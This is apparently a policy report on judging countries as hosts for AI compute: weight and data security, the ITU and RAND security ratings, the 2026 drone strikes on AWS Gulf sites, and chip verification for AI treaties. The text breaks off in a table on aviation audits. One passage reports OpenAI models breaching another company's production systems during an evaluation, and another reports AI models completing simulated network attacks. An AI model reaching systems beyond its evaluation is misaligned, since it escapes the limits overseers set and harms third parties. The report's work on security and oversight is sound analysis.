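Model weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Thieves can break in over the network or recruit an insider. The 10-gigabit connection that lets a foreign user download a 500-billion-parameter model in 13 minutes would let a thief copy it just as fast. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the theft would take just over nine days, which would give the security team a real chance to notice. The cap would slow legitimate downloads of finished models by the same amount.

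The users' data attract the same thieves, and the host state may want the data too. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that this applies even to close allies, which have their own intelligence laws. Quiet pressure on a local technician, unlike a formal demand, leaves no document, so the assessor needs to know who vets the staff as well as what the law permits.

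Chips can be stolen or smuggled out of a site, and the risk depends on the model. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. An operator can also misuse chips without moving them, by secretly renting them to a customer whom the agreement excludes, and site guards would not detect this.

Service can stop even when every building is intact. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

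Break-ins over the network are also getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models of early 2026 could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per full attempt. By July, the strongest closed models got all the way through a simulated corporate network in six or seven of every ten attempts. That test would take a human expert about 20 hours.

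Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, so an assessor should check for those first. But fixing them is no longer enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability during an evaluation and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### The ITU's cybersecurity index

The usual source for a country's security score is an index from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The latest edition, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries and awards up to 20 points on each of five pillars:

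- legal: laws on cybercrime, data protection and critical infrastructure
- technical: incident response teams and the adoption of security standards
- organisational: a national strategy and an agency responsible for it
- capacity development: awareness campaigns, training and school curricula
- cooperation: agreements with other countries, between agencies and with companies

Governments answer "yes", "partial" or "no" to 83 questions, one of which is unscored. They attach evidence, such as a link or a document, and ITU staff check it. Each pillar's score is 20 times the weighted average of the answers, and outside experts recommend the weights. A country with a total of 95 or more is in Tier 1.

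The index measures commitments and institutions, and ITU acknowledges that it records only whether a country's actions are in place, not their quality. A government can therefore earn full marks for having a national strategy, a response team and a training programme even if a data centre in the country still uses default passwords.

Some of ITU's own figures, including regional adoption rates for DNSSEC, show how far commitments can differ from practice. DNSSEC is a system that stops attackers from forging the replies that direct traffic to websites.

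| Region | Providers using DNSSEC (%) | Countries in Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 13.13 | 0 |
| Europe | 11.28 | 20 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 1.52 | 11 |
| Africa | 0.43 | 5 |

The region with the highest DNSSEC adoption has no Tier 1 countries, which is some evidence against reading the tiers as a measure of how well networks resist attack. The evidence is limited because DNSSEC is only one narrow practice and regional averages hide differences between countries.

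Tier 1 is also too crowded to help with a shortlist, because it holds 46 countries, nearly a quarter of the total, all within five points of each other. The answers are old too, since ITU staff collected them in 2023 and 2024, before the first publicly reported espionage campaign in which an AI system did most of the work. According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), data collection for the next edition runs from August to December 2026, and the report should appear in late 2027.

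Individual answers are more useful than the total. In the 2024 edition, 139 countries had a national incident response team and 55 did not. An operator in one of those 55 would have no national team to call when an attack spreads beyond its site. A candidate host's answer on national cybersecurity audits is also worth checking, since 19 countries with a strategy and an action plan did not carry out such audits.

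### RAND's five levels and who can certify them

Facility standards rate a particular system by the attackers it could withstand. The best-known set for AI is the five security levels (SL) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

| Level | Attacks that the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
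| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's team interviewed more than 30 experts and, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then listed the measures needed at each security level. SL4 measures include confidential computing to protect weights in use, an advanced insider-threat programme, vetting of investors, and four independent layers of security. At SL5, the operator keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network, supervises everyone who has access, and has eight independent layers of security.

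RAND also warns that spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in. In the ITU index, by contrast, a government can offset a missing technical measure with more awareness campaigns.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

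The levels also cover only one of the four things to protect. RAND did not cover system availability, so a site could meet SL4 and still be out of action for a year after an air raid. Weight security is also of little value for models that their developers intend to publish, as many academic users of a shared cluster do. Research know-how needs different protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for it, because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away a valuable technique.

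No official body is known to certify sites against RAND's levels. Commercial auditors issue certificates for general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. These certificates are worth having, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, except at classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from running equipment. Monitoring tools designed for office networks may also not keep up with AI traffic.

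American officials are working on better standards. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft threat analysis for the US standards agency, NIST, in July and took comments until 25 September. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held the same month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on an "overlay" for SL5, which adds requirements to an existing set. Until such standards are in force, an operator that describes its site as "SL4" is mostly giving its own opinion, and an assessor should ask who tested the site.

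Certifying a site at the upper levels would require a lot of access. SL4 calls for repeated attempts to steal the weights and to break into the building, and it requires the operator to keep details of its defences secret. The certifier would therefore learn the details the operator most wants to hide. SL4 also includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. In practice, a host outside the American alliance system would have to either admit American assessors or go without certification at these levels. A group of countries could instead appoint a mixed team, but each member would have to trust the others' experts with knowledge of how to break in.

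### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel. Brookings discusses the strikes, and news agencies confirm them from Amazon's statements. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and a third landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, which monitors the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

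AWS divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can withstand an accident that disables one. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. All zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP. That separation helps against a fire or a flood, but one wave of drones can easily cover the distance.

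Amazon's first estimates of the recovery time were far too optimistic. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quoted the company on 3 March as expecting to need at least a day to restore power and connections. In April, after what AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, describes as another strike, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that AWS told customers on 15 September that it could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the Emirati zones. The AFP report in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) gives the same account. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

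The wider damage is less certain. Several Emirati banks had outages at the same time, which Tom's Hardware attributed to the strikes, but The National said the connection was unclear.

Bahrain, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in Tier 1 of the ITU index. Canada and Switzerland are in Tier 2, and New Zealand is in Tier 3 with Libya and Myanmar. The index covers cybersecurity and isn't designed to predict drone attacks. An assessor who used it as the only security indicator would have preferred Bahrain to New Zealand as a site, and users who followed that advice without keeping a copy elsewhere would have lost everything they stored there.

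The risk to a site depends partly on who an enemy believes is using it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain facility as a target because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment, and an American contractor told reporters that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States. The Guard's claim may well be wrong, but the facility's other customers were affected anyway. A research cluster for ten universities should therefore avoid sharing a building with a defence ministry, and the participating countries should ask who else the operator serves.

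Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defence as physical defences, but doubts that they would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. Attackers can also take a large cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates. Even if air defences had stopped 99% of them, at least 28 would have got through. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of compute.

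The cheapest way to protect data and models is to keep a copy abroad, which also helps if a host breaks its contract. A user with a fast connection could easily send one every night. An assessor should treat a law that forbids data to leave the country as a risk to continuity, because it would rule out such copies. Few research programmes could afford a spare cluster of chips, since one with 10,000 GB200s costs roughly $540 million at SemiAnalysis's rack price.

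Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had failed to achieve its aim and that it was misguided to declare the end of the region's AI ambitions. Soliman wrote this in May, four months before Amazon admitted that the data were gone. Soliman may still be right that the strikes should not deter investors, since a company with sites on several continents can absorb the loss of one, but a country whose only share of compute is in the Gulf could not absorb losing it.

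Data centres far from the Gulf are also at risk. Experts told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026) that data centres in the United States could be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose. No established index measures this danger, but an assessor can look at past attacks, foreign military bases in the country and the distance to hostile launch sites. An insurer's quote for war damage would also be informative, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

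### Strict security and outside access

The strictest security measures are hard to combine with sharing. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while a regional cluster may have thousands of users from a dozen countries. An operator at SL5 also bars most outside connections to the isolated network, but remote users need those connections. Inspectors would have trouble too, because the SL4 ban on unauthorised devices could easily apply to their instruments.

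Secrecy can also conflict with continuity. A copy abroad protects a model from drone attacks, but RAND warns that a thief needs only one less secure copy. The user can encrypt the copy and keep the key at home, but SL5 forbids any means of recovering a lost key, so a user who followed that rule and lost the key would lose the copy too.

One remedy is to let people use a model's weights without being able to read them. Users can send questions to the model, or run approved jobs on it, through an interface that never releases the full weights. RAND thinks such interfaces would greatly reduce the tension between security and productivity. They work well for running or adapting someone else's model, but less well for researchers who need to examine a model's internals.

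Confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the operator, goes further when it comes with attestation. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The chip measures the software that someone has loaded onto it and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer.
2. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the software that they approved.
3. Only then does the user release the key that decrypts the data or the weights inside the protected hardware.

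A host, a foreign user and an inspector can each confirm what is running, without seeing the data, by checking the same signed result. Engineers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise presented a multi-party scheme at the NIST workshop. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for production use. Confidential computing also leaves everyone dependent on the chip's manufacturer and cannot stop a host from switching the machine off.

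In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) urges the United States to promote this kind of privacy-preserving technology to ease its partners' worries about sovereignty, and to work on data-centre security in multilateral standards bodies. Egan's stated aim is to strengthen American leadership in AI, so partners may prefer standards they helped write.

A simpler remedy is to keep the most sensitive work off the shared site. Brookings suggests deciding which workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions. For example, a country could train models on public satellite images at a regional cluster and process its health records at home. Something like SL2 or SL3 would then probably be enough for most work on the shared cluster, and foreign users could have fairly open access.

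### Public evidence and site visits

An analyst can work through the middle column of this checklist for every candidate host using desk research. The last column requires the operator's cooperation, so it makes sense to leave it until there is a shortlist.

| To protect | From public data | On a site visit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security certificates, with their scope and date; known breaches; the operator's owners and investors | Results of attempted thefts; number of people who can read the weights; limits on outgoing traffic |
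| Users' data | Disclosure laws; whether a national incident response team exists | Who holds the keys; access logs; how the operator vets staff |
| Chips | Chip model; past smuggling cases | Serial numbers compared with purchase records; checks at the loading bay; disposal of failed chips |
| Continuity | Past attacks; nearby military bases; distance between zones; the operator's other customers | Protection of transformers and cooling; spare parts; a timed restart from a copy in another country |

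The operator will have prepared for the visit, so tests are better evidence than a tour. The timed restart is probably the most valuable item in the table, since it takes a day or two and is hard to fake. A prospective host that refuses a visit before its partners sign is unlikely to be more welcoming to inspectors afterwards.

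## Checking whether a country's compute could be audited

To be audited, a country has to tell inspectors what they should find in a building and then let them in, and somebody has to deal with anything missing. No country has yet gone through such an audit under an AI treaty, but an assessor can still check whether a country has the laws, records and offices that each step would need.

| Step | What happens | What the country must supply |
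|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government lists its AI chips and the sites that hold them | A national register; a law that makes private operators report to it |
| Records | Auditors compare the list with imports, sales and disposals | A duty on operators to keep inventories by serial number; access to customs data |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit sites and look for a sample of the listed chips | Legal power to admit foreign inspectors to private buildings at short notice |
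| Checks on use | Auditors test whether the chips did the work that operators reported | Logs of computing jobs; rules that protect trade and state secrets |
| Follow-up | Auditors and the government resolve discrepancies | A responsible agency with staff, deadlines and power to penalise operators |

An agreement that only concerns where chips are would skip the checks on use, which are by far the hardest.

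### How complete national registers are

The European Union already requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year, though for energy policy purposes. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) examined the first round and found reports from 770 data centres, 35% of an estimated 2,199.

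| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Five other member states also had no usable reports. Sweden's figure was only 7% even though it ranks near the top of the world for the rule of law, so a country with good courts does not necessarily have a good register.

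The 35% is not a compliance rate, however, because the estimated total comes partly from an online directory that operators join voluntarily and includes small sites with no duty to report. Of the 770 sites that did report, only 608 were above the 500-kilowatt limit. The study concludes that the scheme's success rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many sites are above that limit. Auditors of AI chips would face the same difficulty, since they can't tell how complete a register is without an independent count.

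Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that the next round also went badly, because worries about confidentiality compromised it. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data and did so the most openly, which exposed persistent errors. An assessor who marked the Netherlands down for those errors would be penalizing it for its openness.

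Colocation buildings make up 54% of the reporting sites. The rules required colocation operators to collect figures on their tenants' equipment, which Uptime Institute (2025) called "unworkable". An operator may know how much power a tenant draws without knowing which chips are in the racks. A chip registration law should therefore apply to the chips' owners as well as building operators.

Even a complete EU register would be of limited use to a chip auditor, because it covers energy, floor area, water and waste heat but not chips. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) confirms that EU law on data centres concentrates on sustainability and that the AI Act does not address computing capacity. The register does include addresses and power figures, and the officials who run it have practice in chasing operators for data. Few countries outside the EU are likely to start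 with more.

### Balancing imports against the declaration

The next step requires operators' own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what inspectors should receive before a visit, including an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and logs of shipments sent and received. Ordinary American export rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, though the former Data Center Validated End User status did, along with reports every six months. A country that required such logs by law would be asking more of operators than the United States now generally does.

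With these records, auditors can draw up a balance, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Suppose a country started with no AI chips and makes none. Customs records show that it has imported 23,000, its operators report retiring 1,500, and the government declares 20,000. The country should have 21,500 chips, so 1,500 are unaccounted for.

23,000 imported − 1,500 retired − 20,000 declared = 1,500 unexplained

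The auditors expected 21,500 chips, so 7% are unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation. Some chips could be in a warehouse or on their way to a repair shop, a company may have re-exported some, or a customs officer may have counted servers and chips inconsistently. Each of these should leave records, and a competent agency could probably find most of those records within weeks.

The figure for retired chips is also only a claim. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, 23,000 chips would produce about 100 failures a year, and reaching 1,500 would take over 14 years. Operators also retire working chips when better ones arrive, so the claim could easily be true, but the auditors should ask for sales contracts or disposal certificates.

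Whether 1,500 missing chips matter depends on the agreement. SK Telecom's consortium trained the South Korean model A.X K1 on about that many. A gap of that size could be acceptable for a while under a treaty about the largest training runs, but not under one that covered every serious AI developer.

The balance also depends on the accuracy of the trade data. Since Malaysian and Chinese figures for the same server trade differ so widely, auditors need customs records from both trading partners and preferably the manufacturer's sales list. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement could reliably track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. Auditors would still have to rely on the declaration for chips that countries bought before tracking began.

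### Sampling serial numbers

Site inspection is the most mature method. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, inspectors study the documents, check who is showing them round, compare serial numbers in the racks with the list, and confirm that the machines work. They photograph the equipment and write a report on every discrepancy. Attestation is a stronger check, which can prove the identity of a chip that is switched on.

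Nobody needs to look at all 20,000 chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips on the list is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all present is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips, or 1,000, are missing, inspectors who look for 59 random serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If 1%, or 200, are missing, they need to look for 299 to have the same chance, and a sample of 59 would reveal the shortfall only 45% of the time. If the agreement required inspectors to detect a shortfall of 20 chips, the sample would have to grow to about 2,800.

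These sample sizes barely depend on the length of the list, so 59 chips would also be enough for a country with two million. But the sample must be random across all the sites. Checking the 72 chips in one GB200 rack is quicker than finding 59 in different places, but inspectors would learn very little about the other racks. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves, after the government has submitted its final list. If one chip is missing, the cause may be a typing error, and the sensible response is to check a larger sample.

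Sampling a declared list cannot reveal chips that the government left off it. In the example, inspectors could find all 59 chips, or all 20,000, and still know nothing about the other 1,500. They can partly make up for this by also picking chips in the racks and looking them up on the list. That would expose undeclared chips in a declared building, but not an undeclared building.

Operators can deceive inspectors, as American prosecutors alleged in a smuggling case in 2026, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining visits with other checks.

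A country also needs a law that lets foreign inspectors into private premises. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to visit any facility in any member state at short notice, without the state being able to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has ever used this right. Nearly every country belongs to the convention and should have a statute for admitting its inspectors. An assessor can look up that statute and ask whether parliament could extend it to data centres.

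Avellar and Grunewald also describe two cheaper substitutes for a visit. In a video walkthrough, an auditor abroad directs a staff member with a camera from rack to rack. In a return request, the auditor names a chip by its serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby office, which in their American scheme would be an embassy or consulate. Data centres swap faulty chips anyway, so an occasional request would add little work. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but no export authority has tried them, and the office would need secure storage and people who can recognise a genuine chip.

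### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help show where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the measured time covers the trip in both directions. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, and a reply after 2 milliseconds means it is at most about 200 kilometres away.

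A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore could come from Malaysia or from much of Indonesia. To show which country a chip is in, the server usually has to be close to the data centre, so the audited country has to allow such servers on its territory. Its data centre operators also have to let the chips answer. The method does not work on chips still in a warehouse, because they are not connected to anything.

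Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the same 2024 report for a total of less than $1 million over several years. Both figures are small compared with the price of a large cluster, so the difference hardly matters.

Engineers have built a rudimentary form of chip tracking for the H100, but the industry's public and private statements differ on whether it is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia representatives told a congressman that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November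 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports this announcement and adds that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass in early December.

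The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one such mechanism. Many countries may therefore soon have a working inventory check on their territory without joining any treaty. The results would go to the US government, though, and an international agency would need a separate agreement to see them. The act would not cover Huawei's chips, which leaves a large gap in any agreement that includes China.

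### Finding sites that nobody declared

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They consider undeclared sites the weakest point of any monitoring agreement, because every other method starts from chips already known to exist.

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single analysis from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a deliberately hidden site could escape notice even if it had 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

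Most data centres are below the threshold. The median site in the EU's register has 1.3 megawatts of installed computing power. The 1,500 unexplained chips in the example would need about 1.5 megawatts if they were H100s. As chips improve, more computing power also fits under the threshold each year. At the Stargate site's ratio of computing power to electricity in Texas, 10 megawatts now supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. A draft treaty that Scher and others wrote in 2025 would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are too small to find by satellite.

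To find sites below 10 megawatts, auditors depend on paperwork and informants. Public searches alone are not enough, since Epoch AI had located less than half of the world's AI compute after a year of searching. A government can give auditors the grid companies' lists of large, steady customers, although these will also include smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency miners. It can also protect and pay informants. A US bill that the Senate passed in May 2026, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An assessor can check whether a candidate country has a comparable scheme and whether it has ever paid a reward.

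### Checking what the chips did

An agreement may also limit what operators do with their chips, for instance by banning training runs above a certain size. Auditors then have to examine what the chips are used to compute.

Electricity use is the simplest evidence, because training a large model draws a lot of power at a steady rate. Training BLOOM, an older open model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Ansari rates power measurement as ready for detecting large clusters, but a climate simulation can look much the same as a training run, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, which would mean misjudging 500 jobs in every 10,000. Researchers have tested these programs only where operators cooperate.

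Inspectors can also restrict what a cluster is physically able to do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run models for users but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. However, the operator could not use the cluster for legitimate training either.

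Rerunning declared work gives the most detailed evidence. The designs differ, but in outline they work like this:

1. Devices on the cluster's network connections record a time-stamped fingerprint of all traffic. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but changes if the data change.
2. The operator keeps the data and declares which jobs it ran.
3. Auditors choose some of the jobs and run parts of them again on computers that both sides trust.
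4. They compare the results with the fingerprints. A match shows that the declared job did produce the recorded traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step but leaves open how to judge whether a declared job is allowed. The bigger obstacle is getting computers that all parties trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where software compares the secret data with the rules and reports only the result. A country with few chips of its own might be well placed to host the site if both sides trusted it.

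Auditors don't have to check every job if the operator documents enough of its chips' time to show that too little is left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The share the operator must document depends heavily on the treaty's limit for a training run. The 20,000 declared chips can work for about 175 million chip-hours a year. If each is an H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 40% of those hours, so the country would have to account for just over 60%. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty, would take 0.4%, so the country would have to account for 99.6%, including tests and crashed jobs. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list set the limit at 10²⁷, which these chips could not reach in a year even if they did nothing else. A country could therefore be ready for one treaty and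 far from ready for another that differs only in its limit.

Operators will resist audits unless the law protects their secrets. The country needs penalties for inspectors who leak, a rule on what they may copy or photograph, and a procedure for resolving disputes about access. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose that equipment. An assessor can check this separation from a site plan, and it is much cheaper to arrange before construction than after.

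### Whether verification is feasible now

Researchers appear to disagree about how much of this is possible today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Scher and wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is optimistic. Its *Summary* of the 2024 report says governments could start physical inspections "almost immediately". Harack and colleagues find that many agreements can be verified with existing hardware. Ansari, a computer engineer, concludes that the methods most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

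Their detailed findings differ less than these headlines. Scher and Thiergart say that the "vast majority" of the methods they review need years of research. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable now, but rules on what data centres compute as verifiable only after five years of serious effort. Ansari is cautious overall but classes physical inspection as ready. By all of their assessments, a government could start counting chips in 2026 but could not check a rival's computing in detail.

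| Method | What it can establish | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Listed chips are present | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Video walkthrough | Listed chips are present, with less certainty | Ready; similar remote checks exist in other fields |
| Return request | A named chip is still nearby | Untried |
| Signal delay | A connected chip is within a certain distance | Prototype for H100s; Nvidia is introducing its own software |
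| Power measurement | A large cluster is running | Ready for rough detection; weak on the type of work |
| Network recording | Declared jobs match the traffic | Research stage |
| Rerunning declared work | A job was what the operator said | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Metering inside the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Years of research, then years to replace old chips |

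Researchers disagree about what could replace the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that access often can, because an inspector who may enter at any time and leave cameras behind has less need for specialised chips. Harack and colleagues favour devices attached to the network, which they think engineers might design and install in as little as several months. Ansari's longest estimate is for meters built into the chips, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough data centres. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, such meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

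Network devices look more promising for an agreement this decade because they do not require redesigning or replacing chips. But Harack and colleagues concede that the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown, and their forecast assumes political will that the US government has not shown. A country's readiness for inspections is therefore worth scoring now, while its readiness for checks on how compute is used depends mostly on whether operators keep good logs and would accept new equipment on their networks.

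### Follow-up and an international inspectorate

To find out what happened to the 1,500 chips, the country needs an agency that can demand documents from private companies, set deadlines and impose penalties. An assessor should ask for the agency's name, the number of technical staff it has and its last three enforcement cases. Few countries have such an agency for AI chips. The American export-control agency, BIS, is probably the most experienced, but Avellar and Grunewald find it short of money and dependent on outdated technology. They do not expect the $450 million that the government requested for BIS in 2027 to fill the gap. They would add accredited private auditors, but there is no system for accrediting them.

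If the agency cannot or will not explain the gap, the case goes to whatever body the treaty has set up. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases, and institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

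They therefore propose a new organisation with an inspectorate like that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has long experience of working with private industry. Its monitoring system would be modelled on the network of 337 facilities that detects nuclear tests, but would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked odd.

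An anomaly would automatically trigger some of those visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this so that no state has to make an accusation. States have been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally, which may help to explain why none has used its right to request a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. An automatic trigger would need a known rate of false alarms, which does not exist for power data. A country inspected every month because an aluminium smelter was busy would soon stop cooperating.

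Staffing could be just as difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical-weapons body also limits staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people. An inspectorate could probably recruit enough people for site visits, because counting serial numbers does not require a highly paid engineer. It would struggle to find people who can judge a disputed training log. A country that can lend a dozen such experts for several years would therefore be more useful as an auditor than one that offers a hundred general inspectors.

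## Assessing institutions directly: methods from aviation, finance and nuclear oversight

An agency with a legal duty to trace missing chips may barely function, and someone reading the statutes from abroad could easily miss this. For decades, international teams in aviation, finance and nuclear energy have dealt with the same problem by visiting countries, questioning officials and reading their files to judge whether institutions do their job. These visits reveal far more about a single agency than a national rule-of-law score can, and they have gone on long enough for their faults to be well known.

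### Aviation: 851 questions for each government

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited how well governments supervise their own airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions". ICAO's *USOAP* (2026) gives the current number as 851, up from 790 in the previous edition. To get a "satisfactory" mark, a government has to show that it does everything the question covers and produce the evidence. The overall score, called effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions that it passes:

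effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Questions about aircraft manufacture, for example, don't apply to a country that makes no aircraft. A country that passes 510 of 750 applicable questions scores 68%. The world average in 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO.

Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the parts a working regulator needs. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives averages for 159 states.

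| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that gives inspectors powers, including access to sites and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
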